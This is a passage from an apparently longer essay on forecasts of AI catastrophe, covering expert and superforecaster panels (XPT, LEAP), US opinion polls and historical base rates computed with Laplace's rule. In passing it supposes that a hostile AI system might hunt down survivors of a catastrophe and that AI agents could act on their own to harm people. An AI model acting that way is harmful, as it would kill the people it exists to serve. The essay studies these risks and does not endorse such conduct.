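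Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that forecasters don't yet know how to elicit very low probabilities, so the XPT's numbers could be too high or too low. In the experiment from the same project, college graduates' estimates fell almost a millionfold after they saw examples of rare events. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would be less suggestible, since most of the experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but the institute had not tested it.

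### A panel that answers every month

LEAP, which began in June 2025, replaced the single tournament with monthly surveys. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer many of the same questions. In the first three surveys, the four groups of experts gave similar forecasts. Their answers differed significantly in 32 of 408 comparisons, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

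In 2026 the panel forecast harms and benefits under the same two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The survey on risks ran from 19 May to 10 June, and the survey on benefits ran from 16 June to 7 July.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
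|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | about 30% | 67% |
| US cybercrime losses reported for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

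Forecasters expect rapid AI progress to multiply the risk of a catastrophe by five for 2050 and 2100, and by about twelve for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both optimists and pessimists attributed the increase to governments and everyone else having less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting before then.

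Experts also expected rapid progress to change politics. They gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Such a change could harm hundreds of millions of people without raising the catastrophe figures, which count only deaths.

The panel considers smaller disasters likely. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. The superforecasters are the more pessimistic group here, so their low numbers in the XPT reflect doubt about extreme outcomes rather than a general belief that AI is harmless. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens,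 has an even chance of coming by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031.

Saeri and colleagues' panel gave higher numbers for the near future. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), its members saw a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that could cost millions of lives. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they rated each risk anonymously over three rounds in late 2025 and read one another's reasoning between rounds. A quarter of LEAP's 62% is only about 15% by 2031, for an event that need kill no more than 50 people. Any event that kills millions would also meet LEAP's threshold, so the two panels disagree. One reason may be that Saeri and colleagues asked about a world of business as usual, with no new countermeasures. They also asked about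 24 risks one at a time, and people who concentrate on a single danger tend to rate it higher.

### Hope and worry from the same cause

Forecasters expected rapid AI progress to help some countries more than others. In the median expert's rapid scenario, growth in advanced economies more than doubles, while emerging and developing economies grow at close to 6% in 2050, about the same rate as in the 2000s. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some panellists expected AI and robots to draw manufacturing back to rich countries, closing the route by which poorer countries have moved workers into more productive jobs. Many also doubted that new drugs would soon do much against malaria or tuberculosis, because deaths from these diseases are largely due to poverty and weak health systems. Others replied that AI might reduce that poverty.

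World average life satisfaction was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6. Panellists often explained these flat forecasts by pointing to how stable life satisfaction had been. Even the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely changed the average.

Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, ignores anything in between, and accepts the experts' medians. Her probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If there is no catastrophe, she expects US life expectancy to reach 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 85 = 87 years. Then she sees a run of impressive new systems and raises her probability of rapid progress to 60%. Her probability of catastrophe rises to 6.8%, and her forecast of life expectancy rises to 91 years. The same evidence has made her both more hopeful and more worried,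 which a poll would miss if it made her choose between optimism and pessimism.

The harms and benefits are roughly similar in size. At today's population, raising the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people by eight percentage points adds at least 64 million expected deaths. Preventing 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases would save that many people in about 55 years. This comparison leaves out the benefits of longer lives and faster growth, as well as the additional deaths from catastrophes that kill far more than 800 million people.

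In an earlier LEAP survey, from April and May 2026, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Their views on particular effects were more mixed. Of the experts, 72.7% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

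The same survey asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 (comparable to electricity), 24% to level 9 (comparable to agriculture) and 11% to level 10 (comparable to the rise of humans). Among panellists who had also answered nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These shifts are modest, but they are better evidence of changing opinion than most comparisons between surveys because the same people answered the same question both times. The scale measures only the size of the impact, so someone who moves from 8 to 10 might expect AI to be very good for humanity or to end it.

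### A forecast about other forecasters

Readers need the probability of rapid progress to combine the panel's conditional forecasts into one overall probability. In the survey for the first LEAP report, experts instead estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in December 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the report originally misreported as a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match that scenario.

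The share of the panel that a panellist expects to choose "rapid" can be far from the probability he gives to rapid progress. For example, a panellist might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 95% of the panel to recognise it if it comes and 15% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. He should then expect 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". A colleague who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, but expects 70% of the panel to recognise it and 3% to choose it wrongly, should also expect about 23%.

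The institute asked panellists to predict a vote because people may still dispute in 2030 which scenario came true, whereas a vote count gives a definite result for scoring the forecasts. After critics pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Even so, the 23% is probably a blend of answers to different questions. The question ran to more than three pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had answered the simpler question by mistake.

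The error affected one of the 18 questions, and the 2026 forecasts of catastrophe don't depend on it. The panel's AGI forecast also relies on a future vote, but the experts gave a probability directly. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2050 as the midpoint of the forecast dates if that happens. To count as AGI, a system must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

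Near-term progress may already be faster than the panel expected. In the same survey, experts predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the research organisation METR had already measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. If panellists generally underestimate the pace of progress, the rapid column deserves more weight, and both the benefits and the risks are larger there.

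### Which figures can be compared

The XPT and LEAP define a global catastrophe in the same way, and both give figures for 2100, but LEAP's assume either slow or rapid AI progress, while the XPT's are unconditional. The XPT's AI experts gave 12% in 2022, and LEAP's experts give only 10% even if progress is rapid. LEAP's experts therefore seem less worried, whatever chance they assign to rapid progress. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022, because the two panels are made up of different people. The XPT recruited from a much smaller pool of people who had published on catastrophic risks, while LEAP also draws on economists, engineers and policy researchers.

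The forecasts for 2030 are even harder to compare, because the XPT took place more than seven years before 2030 and LEAP's survey on risks less than four.

The XPT's extinction figures have no counterpart in LEAP's 2026 survey on risks, which covered any death toll of 10% of humanity or more. Comparing them with the AI Impacts survey is also risky, because its broadest question includes disempowerment and sets no deadline. News reports still quote the XPT's 3% on its own. IDM, for example, presents it as the tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century, but it is the median forecast of 29 AI experts. The 88 superforecasters who answered the same question gave 0.38%.

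## What does the public expect?

Members of the public also took part in the XPT, and their median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%. Their answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 all fall between those of the superforecasters and the AI experts. People sound far more frightened in opinion polls. In September 2026, 37% of Americans called the risk that AI destroys humanity significant or almost certain. Yet three months earlier, members of the public had given a much lower probability than experts to an AI disaster that kills at least 50 people.

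### Shared worries, different hopes

In 2024 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

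| Pew surveys, 2024 | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
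| More worried about too little regulation than too much | about 60% | 56% |

The public and AI experts worry about many of the same harms, but a much smaller share of the public expects to benefit personally. This is unsurprising, since the experts work on AI or study it for a living.

Pew recruited the adults by drawing home addresses at random, so they represent the country well. The experts had written papers or given talks for 21 AI conferences, and they represent only those who chose to reply. Among the experts, 63% of men expected a positive effect, but only 36% of women did. The overall figure was 56%, so about three-quarters of the experts must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's figure. Experts on the LEAP panel gave almost the same answer in 2026 (57.5%), so Pew's result is probably not peculiar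 to its sample.

These survey results don't measure fear of catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs and leave people lonelier can call its effect bad without thinking about extinction.

Americans do not seem to have warmed to AI since then. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years. In an NBC News poll from late February and early March 2026, 57% of voters thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite (Washington Times, 2026).

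### A poll in a month of alarm

The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% described the risk of AI destroying humanity as "almost certain", 20% as significant and 26% as moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. More respondents wanted to pause AI development (48%) than continue it (31%).

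Coxon had resigned from Anthropic days earlier, and Amodei had called for a slowdown on 12 September. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The news coverage is therefore one possible explanation for Politico's result.

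Comparisons with earlier polls give that explanation little support. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, a difference that chance could explain in a sample of 1,277. Quinnipiac University found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

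Reuters and Ipsos also asked 4,415 US adults in May 2023 whether AI could threaten civilisation. *61% of Americans believe AI threatens civilization, reveals new poll* (Papadopoulos, 2023) reports that 61% agreed, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Politico's results three years later were almost identical: 63% saw at least a moderate risk, 22% saw little or none, and about 15% gave neither answer. The questions differ, since threatening civilisation is milder than destroying humanity. Warnings were also in the news in 2023, when an open letter had recently demanded a six-month halt to AI development, so people may have been more anxious than usual during both polls.

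The two parties' voters did change places on AI risk. Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds* reports that in 2023, 70% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters considered AI a threat to humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. In 2026, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump's. Nothing about the technology explains the reversal. Biden was president during the first poll, while Trump was president and playing down the danger during the second, so some people's answers probably depend on who is in charge.

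Americans worry about AI for different reasons. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. AI researchers in the London survey of 2024 also named malicious use more often than any other worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people, but were optimistic about scientific advances and preferred slowing development to stopping it.

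All these polls were of Americans, and the later ones took place during a political argument about AI in the US. They can't show what people expect in countries with different companies, governments and likely effects on jobs.

### Words, numbers and deadlines

In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public gave the smaller AI disaster (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050) a 35% chance, while experts gave it 62%. This seems to conflict with Politico's poll, because anyone who thinks AI might well destroy humanity should think it even more likely that AI will kill at least 50 people.

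Much of the clash may come from the word "risk". People judge how large a risk is partly by how bad the outcome would be, so a 5% chance that a bridge will collapse seems far larger than a 5% chance of rain. An AI researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could sincerely call that risk significant, and a superforecaster who gives it 1% could call it moderate. So Politico's poll can't show that the public considers extinction more likely than experts do.

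Even "almost certain" is unclear. Landymore takes it to mean that people are almost certain AI *could* wipe everyone out, whereas The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) takes it to mean that AI almost certainly *will*. Someone who is almost certain that AI could do this can still expect that it won't.

People's answers also depend on the deadline in the question. LEAP's question ends in 2050, while Politico's poll was about AI eventually destroying humanity. In a 2023 YouGov poll that also had no deadline, 44% considered it at least somewhat likely that AI would end the human race. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked a different sample that year about extinction from AI, 66% chose "not at all likely" for the next ten years and 46% chose it for the next 50. When it asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

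The answer options also affect the results. Politico's respondents could choose between a pause and continued development, and almost half chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options. Only 30% of its respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

People may also expect less from AI than experts do and trust its makers less. In Pew's surveys, 62% of experts and 33% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who doubts that AI will be running power grids by 2050 has less reason to expect a disaster there, but can still think the companies are reckless. This is only part of the explanation at best, because the public was *more* likely than experts to expect job losses among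 musicians, teachers and doctors.

### How the scale changes the answer

In the experiment where college graduates cut their estimates of AI risk almost a millionfold, the researchers also asked about human extinction from all causes. When people answered in percentages, their median probability of extinction by 2100 was 5%, or 1 in 20. When the researchers asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 30 million. A government would have to treat extinction as an emergency if it believed the first figure, but could reasonably ignore the subject if it believed the second.

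The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which did. One pointed out that people mostly see odds used for long shots such as lotteries, and percentages for events such as elections, which could easily go either way. Another expected the examples of rare events to have the larger effect. An employee of the institute said the size of the drop had surprised the team.

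Many people seem to believe that extinction is possible but very unlikely, and to express this with whatever number looks very unlikely on the scale they are given. Their 2% estimate for AI extinction in the XPT therefore deserves little weight as a number. LEAP's 35% is probably more reliable, because it concerns a more ordinary kind of disaster and is far from zero.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on surveys of a Harvard audience that came to hear Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 more, and then took questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their mean probability of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and their median estimate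 rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

| Prior knowledge of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience was already too worried to be representative of the university or the country.

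The changes during the event are more informative, because they compare people with themselves. Before the talk, newcomers and well-read attendees gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the newcomers' estimates were higher, and their confidence had also risen the most. Unlike most of the XPT's experts, who hardly changed their estimates, the newcomers had few settled views. The case for doom may have been the first full argument they had heard on the subject, and a persuasive sceptic might have lowered their estimates just as much.

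Politeness towards the speaker may also explain some of the change, although the survey was anonymous. Soares is one of the study's two authors. Both surveys took place on the same evening, so nobody knows how many people kept their new opinion. The fall among experts is too small to interpret because it comes from only two people.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Few people outside the field have much reason to know how hard advanced AI will be to control. On the XPT's short-range questions, educated members of the public were substantially less accurate than both the experts and the superforecasters. Their opinions are therefore weak evidence about the size of the risk. But expertise in AI doesn't qualify anyone to decide which risks other people should accept. Patients decide whether to have an operation, even though their surgeons know better how often it goes wrong.

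Polls are better evidence of what people want and what they would consent to. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the US to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23% thought the opposite. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Question wording could shift any of these figures by several points, but reversing the majorities would take a much larger shift.

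People who agree on how dangerous advanced AI is can still disagree about whether to go ahead with it. Suppose an AI researcher and a truck driver both give catastrophe a 5% chance. The researcher expects interesting work, a good salary and perhaps a cure for a disease that runs in her family. The driver expects to lose his job. He can reasonably reject a gamble that she accepts, without either of them being wrong about the odds.

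People's preferences depend partly on what they believe will happen. If the public adopted the LEAP experts' forecasts, it would expect more AI accidents by 2050, but it might also expect longer lives and faster growth. The polls don't show whether that would make people more or less willing to go ahead with advanced AI.

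## Which historical base rates bear on the question?

Several historical base rates might bear on advanced AI: how long species last, how many new technologies ended in disaster, and what happened to people who met a stronger rival. They give starting estimates that range from a few thousandths of a percent to more than 80%.

### How long species last

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how likely humanity is to go extinct from natural causes alone. They based the estimate on how long our species has already survived, which is at least 200,000 years, because there were no past human extinctions to count and adding up known hazards such as asteroids would have missed the unknown ones.

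If the yearly risk of extinction has stayed constant at μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, so a higher risk is unlikely but far from impossible. Over a century, these limits come to about 0.7% and 0.1%. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the 0.1% limit to about 0.01%.

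Other evidence is consistent with a low risk of human extinction from natural causes. The highest mammal extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is equivalent to about 0.02% per species per century. Humans' extinct close relatives typically lasted between 600,000 and a million years. Asteroids at least 5 km wide hit the Earth only about once every six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may be much more frequent, perhaps one every 17,000 years, but people in South Africa thrived before and after an enormous one 74,000 years ago.

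Humanity's record of survival is the longest record available, and it covers hazards that nobody has identified. But it applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. No earlier century contained advanced AI, so a 5% estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction this century doesn't contradict the record. The record does suggest that if humanity dies out soon, people will probably have caused it.

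### Twenty-four technologies and no extinctions

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, in *Economic Transformations*, attribute the West's rising living standards to technological revolutions over the past 10,000 years. They list 24 "general-purpose technologies", including the domestication of plants, writing, printing, steam engines, electricity, computers and nanotechnology. To qualify, a technology must start with much room for improvement, spread widely, find many uses and set off changes elsewhere in the economy. AI fits this description well, and none of the 24 technologies caused human extinction.

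Zero disasters in 24 cases doesn't make the risk zero, just as a new driver's first 24 safe trips don't prove that he will never crash. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns such a record into an estimate. Call the unknown risk per technology p, and suppose that every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely before anyone looks at the record. For a given p, the chance that n technologies in a row spare humanity is (1 − p)^n. A long safe run therefore counts heavily against high values of p. The estimate for the next technology is the average of p, after weighting each value by how well it fits the run:

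∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. With n = 24, the answer is 1/26, or about 3.8%. Adding two imaginary cases to the record, one disastrous and one harmless, gives the same result, because the record then has one disaster in 26 cases.

The rule works equally well for centuries of human survival. The table also includes a variant by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who gave more initial weight to values of p near 0 and near 1. This changes the formula to 0.5/(n + 1).

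| Unit counted | Cases without extinction | Laplace's estimate for the next one | Jeffreys' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | 1/26 = 3.8% | 0.5/25 = 2% |
| Centuries of *Homo sapiens* | 2,000 | 1/2,002 = 0.05% | 0.5/2,001 = 0.025% |
| Centuries of the genus *Homo* | 20,000 | 1/20,002 = 0.005% | 0.5/20,001 = 0.0025% |

Humanity has never died out, but applying Laplace's rule to that record gives a probability of extinction 77 times as high for the next general-purpose technology as for the next century. AI could be both the next general-purpose technology and the biggest change of the next century, so a forecaster could defend starting from either figure.

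The gap comes from counting technologies instead of time. The estimate is higher because there have been so few technologies, and switching between long and short units of time doesn't raise it. After n safe years, Laplace's rule gives m/(n + m + 1) as the chance of at least one disaster in the next m years. For 200,000 safe years and the next 100, that is 100/200,101, which is again 0.05%.

With so few cases, the estimate also depends heavily on the starting assumption. Laplace's rule gives 1/2 when n is zero, so someone applying it before the invention of farming would have given farming an even chance of ending humanity. Few people would accept that, and the 3.8% still partly reflects this pessimistic starting point. If someone instead starts from a risk of one in 1,000, held as firmly as if she had already seen 1,000 cases with a single disaster, 24 safe cases lower her estimate only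 to one in 1,024.

Humanity's survival of all 24 technologies can still rule out some very high risks. If each had carried a 10% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all of them would have been about 8%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set their lower limit by excluding risks that would have given humanity less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving. The same standard puts the risk per technology below about 9%, while their one-in-a-million standard puts it only below 44%. If the risk had been 1% each time, humanity would have had a 79% chance of surviving all 24, so we can't use its survival to tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

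The choice of technologies is debatable. In a review of *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Mokyr (2006) asks why the list includes ships but not the screw, the pulley, the lever or the ball bearing. Adding those four would lower Laplace's estimate from 3.8% to 3.3%. The list also includes biotechnology and nanotechnology, which are still developing and could yet do great harm. Removing only those two would raise the estimate from 3.8% to 4.2%.

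These changes are small, and they matter less than the fact that nothing on the list could make its own plans or do every kind of work that people do. The list is a reasonable starting point for someone who thinks AI will remain a tool, but much less so for someone who expects it to act independently.

### Disasters that left survivors

Survivors can record disasters short of extinction, but even the worst events of the past century fall below the forecasting panels' threshold for a global catastrophe, which is the death of 10% of humanity within five years. The Second World War killed around 3% of the world's people over six years. Estimates for the 1918 influenza pandemic range from about 1% to 5%.

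The best candidate is the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, most of them between 1347 and 1351. The deaths in Europe alone may have come close to a tenth of humanity, and the plague also killed huge numbers in the Middle East and North Africa. But fourteenth-century population figures are rough, so nobody can be sure the plague passed the threshold.

When a record contains k disasters in n cases, Laplace's rule estimates the probability of disaster in the next case as (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the Black Death was the only global catastrophe in the past ten centuries, the estimate for the next century is 2/12, or 17%. If there were no global catastrophes, it is 1/12, or 8%. The XPT's median forecasts of a catastrophe from any cause were similar, at 20% among domain experts and 9% among superforecasters.

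This record is useful because it covers actual mass deaths, so forecasters don't have to guess about unprecedented events. But the best candidate was a disease that struck people who knew nothing about bacteria, and it has little bearing on AI. A forecaster would have to estimate separately how much AI adds to the total risk.

The record also suggests that killing a large part of humanity is much easier than killing everyone. Europe regained its population within about two centuries of the plague. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Unlike a plague or a famine, however, a hostile AI system might look for survivors.

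### Nuclear weapons and near misses

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a technology whose makers knew it could kill hundreds of millions of people. Rival states have had them since 1949, and in those 77 years nobody has used one in war. Laplace's rule gives 1/79, or 1.3%, for a nuclear war in the next year and 24/102, or about 24%, for at least one by 2050.

Few nuclear wars, if any, would kill everyone. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 would. On that assumption, the 24% becomes an extinction risk of about 0.02% by 2050. They also report that John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 between one in three and even. If he was right, and the same assumption holds, the extinction risk in that year alone was more than four times their near-certain upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes.

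No nuclear exchange has ever occurred, but near misses might add information about how likely one is. Besides the Cuban missile crisis, the best-known near misses are four false alarms. In 1979 a training tape made American screens show a large Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip had much the same effect. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that an alert about incoming American missiles was false. In 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack.

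With five near misses and no war, Laplace's rule gives a 1/7 chance, about 14%, that the next one will end in war. If historians found 15 more, that chance would fall to 1/22, or 4.5%, but near misses would also turn out to be four times as common. Multiplying the yearly rate of near misses by the chance that one ends in war gives a 0.9% chance of war each year with five near misses and 1.2% with 20. Finding more near misses therefore makes the world seem much more dangerous but doesn't change the estimate very much. Knowing how close each one came to war would change it more.

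People who expect AI to go well can point out that governments have avoided nuclear war for almost 80 years, despite distrusting each other and making serious mistakes. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and making the material for a bomb takes large industrial plants. A warhead also can't copy itself or decide to launch. AI is software that companies sell to millions of people, so governments may find it much harder to contain.

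### Failed predictions of doom

People have often predicted that a technology would bring disaster. In 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow warned that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, went to court because they feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A sceptic can reasonably ask why warnings about AI should prove more accurate, especially as each generation seems to find its own danger uniquely convincing.

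There is no agreed list of predictions of human extinction, so the base rate depends on which ones the compiler counts. Laplace's rule gives the next prediction a 4.5% chance of coming true if 20 have failed, and 0.5% if 200 have. A compiler could reach 200 by including enough cranks, but their failures would be weak evidence about a warning from people who build the technology.

Sometimes people prevent a predicted disaster by acting on the warning. Programmers spent years repairing software before the year 2000, and little went wrong when the date arrived. Counting that warning as a false alarm would ignore the effect of the repairs.

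Nobody would survive to record that a prediction of extinction had come true, so warnings about smaller harms are a fairer test. For example, doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, and they were right. A list of comparable warnings and their outcomes would show how often such fears are justified, though it would not cover anything as extreme as extinction.

Promises about new technology have failed too. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity too cheap to meter. A forecaster who discounts warnings about AI because earlier warnings failed should discount promises of an AI golden age for the same reason.

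### Meeting a more capable rival

Many people who fear AI think it could do to humans what humans have done to other animals. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* estimates that about 543 vertebrate species have been lost since 1900. If the species now on the brink also disappear by 2050, the total will be 1,058. At the natural background rate, only nine of the 29,400 species in the study would disappear in those 150 years, so humans would have raised the extinction rate to 117 times its natural level.

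Still, 543 is less than 2% of those 29,400 species, and even 1,058 is under 4%. Most vertebrate species have so far survived sharing the planet with humans, a far more capable species.

Humans' closest relatives did much worse. At least four other kinds of human were alive within the past 100,000 years or so, and all are now extinct: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans, and two small species on islands in Indonesia and the Philippines. If we count these as four encounters that all ended in displacement, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 (83%) chance that the next encounter will end the same way. The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say only that our lineage probably drove some human species to extinction, and both Neanderthals and Denisovans interbred with our ancestors, so part of their DNA survives.

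Encounters between human societies have ended in many ways. Europeans conquered most of the Americas, where violence and unfamiliar diseases killed a large majority of the inhabitants over the following century or so. Japan and Thailand kept their independence, and Japan caught up with Europe's powers within about two generations. We can't calculate a rate without an agreed list of such encounters, but these cases make it hard to argue that the weaker side always dies out. Weaker societies lost control much more often than they died out. In 1914 European states and their former colonies governed most of the world's land, and its inhabitants had seldom had a choice.

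This is the only one of these reference classes in which the danger comes from a rival's greater ability, which is what many researchers fear about AI. But no species or society designed its rival. AI developers, at least for now, have options that the Neanderthals didn't have with *Homo sapiens*: they can choose what their systems want, test a few first and refuse to make any more. How much these options help depends on whether the developers' methods work, which we can't learn by counting extinct species.

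### What earlier technologies gave people

Past benefits are easier to measure than extinction risks because they have already happened. Global life expectancy at birth rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 in 2023. In the United States, it rose from 47 to about 79 over the same period, a gain of roughly 2.6 years per decade.

The LEAP experts' rapid-progress forecast of a life expectancy of 95 years by 2100 would mean a gain of about 2.1 years per decade, which is slower than the US gain since 1900. The forecast is more ambitious than it looks, because much of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths among babies and young children. Rich countries can't repeat that gain, so further gains have to come from keeping old people alive longer.

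Forecasts of economic growth depart much further from the historical record. By common estimates, the steam engine raised labour productivity by 0.34% a year, industrial robots by 0.36%, and information technology by 0.6% in its strongest period, from 1995 to 2005. LEAP's rapid-progress forecast of 5% growth is about three points above normal, so AI would add around five times as much as information technology did in that period.

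These annual figures may understate what a new technology eventually does. Many of its applications can lie far in the future, a point Mokyr credits to Lipsey and his co-authors. Productivity can even fall at first, while firms build infrastructure and retrain their staff. It is also hard to trace gains to particular inventions, especially in health. Clean water and vaccines saved enormous numbers of lives, but neither is among the 24.

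A forecaster who expects AI to add half a percentage point to growth, as earlier technologies did, can consistently use those technologies' safety record to estimate its risks. That record is harder to justify using if the forecaster expects growth far outside the historical range. If AI does five times as much for the economy as computers did, it is probably a different kind of technology, and its dangers may be different too.

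### Records that nobody could have seen

Anyone who counts past human extinctions will get zero, however high the risk was, because an extinction would have left nobody to count it. This looks like survivorship bias, which means judging a danger only by the people who survived it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that it leads scientists to underestimate the risk of natural disasters. The anthropic shadow is their name for the part of the possible past that no one could observe, such as a giant asteroid impact a million years ago.

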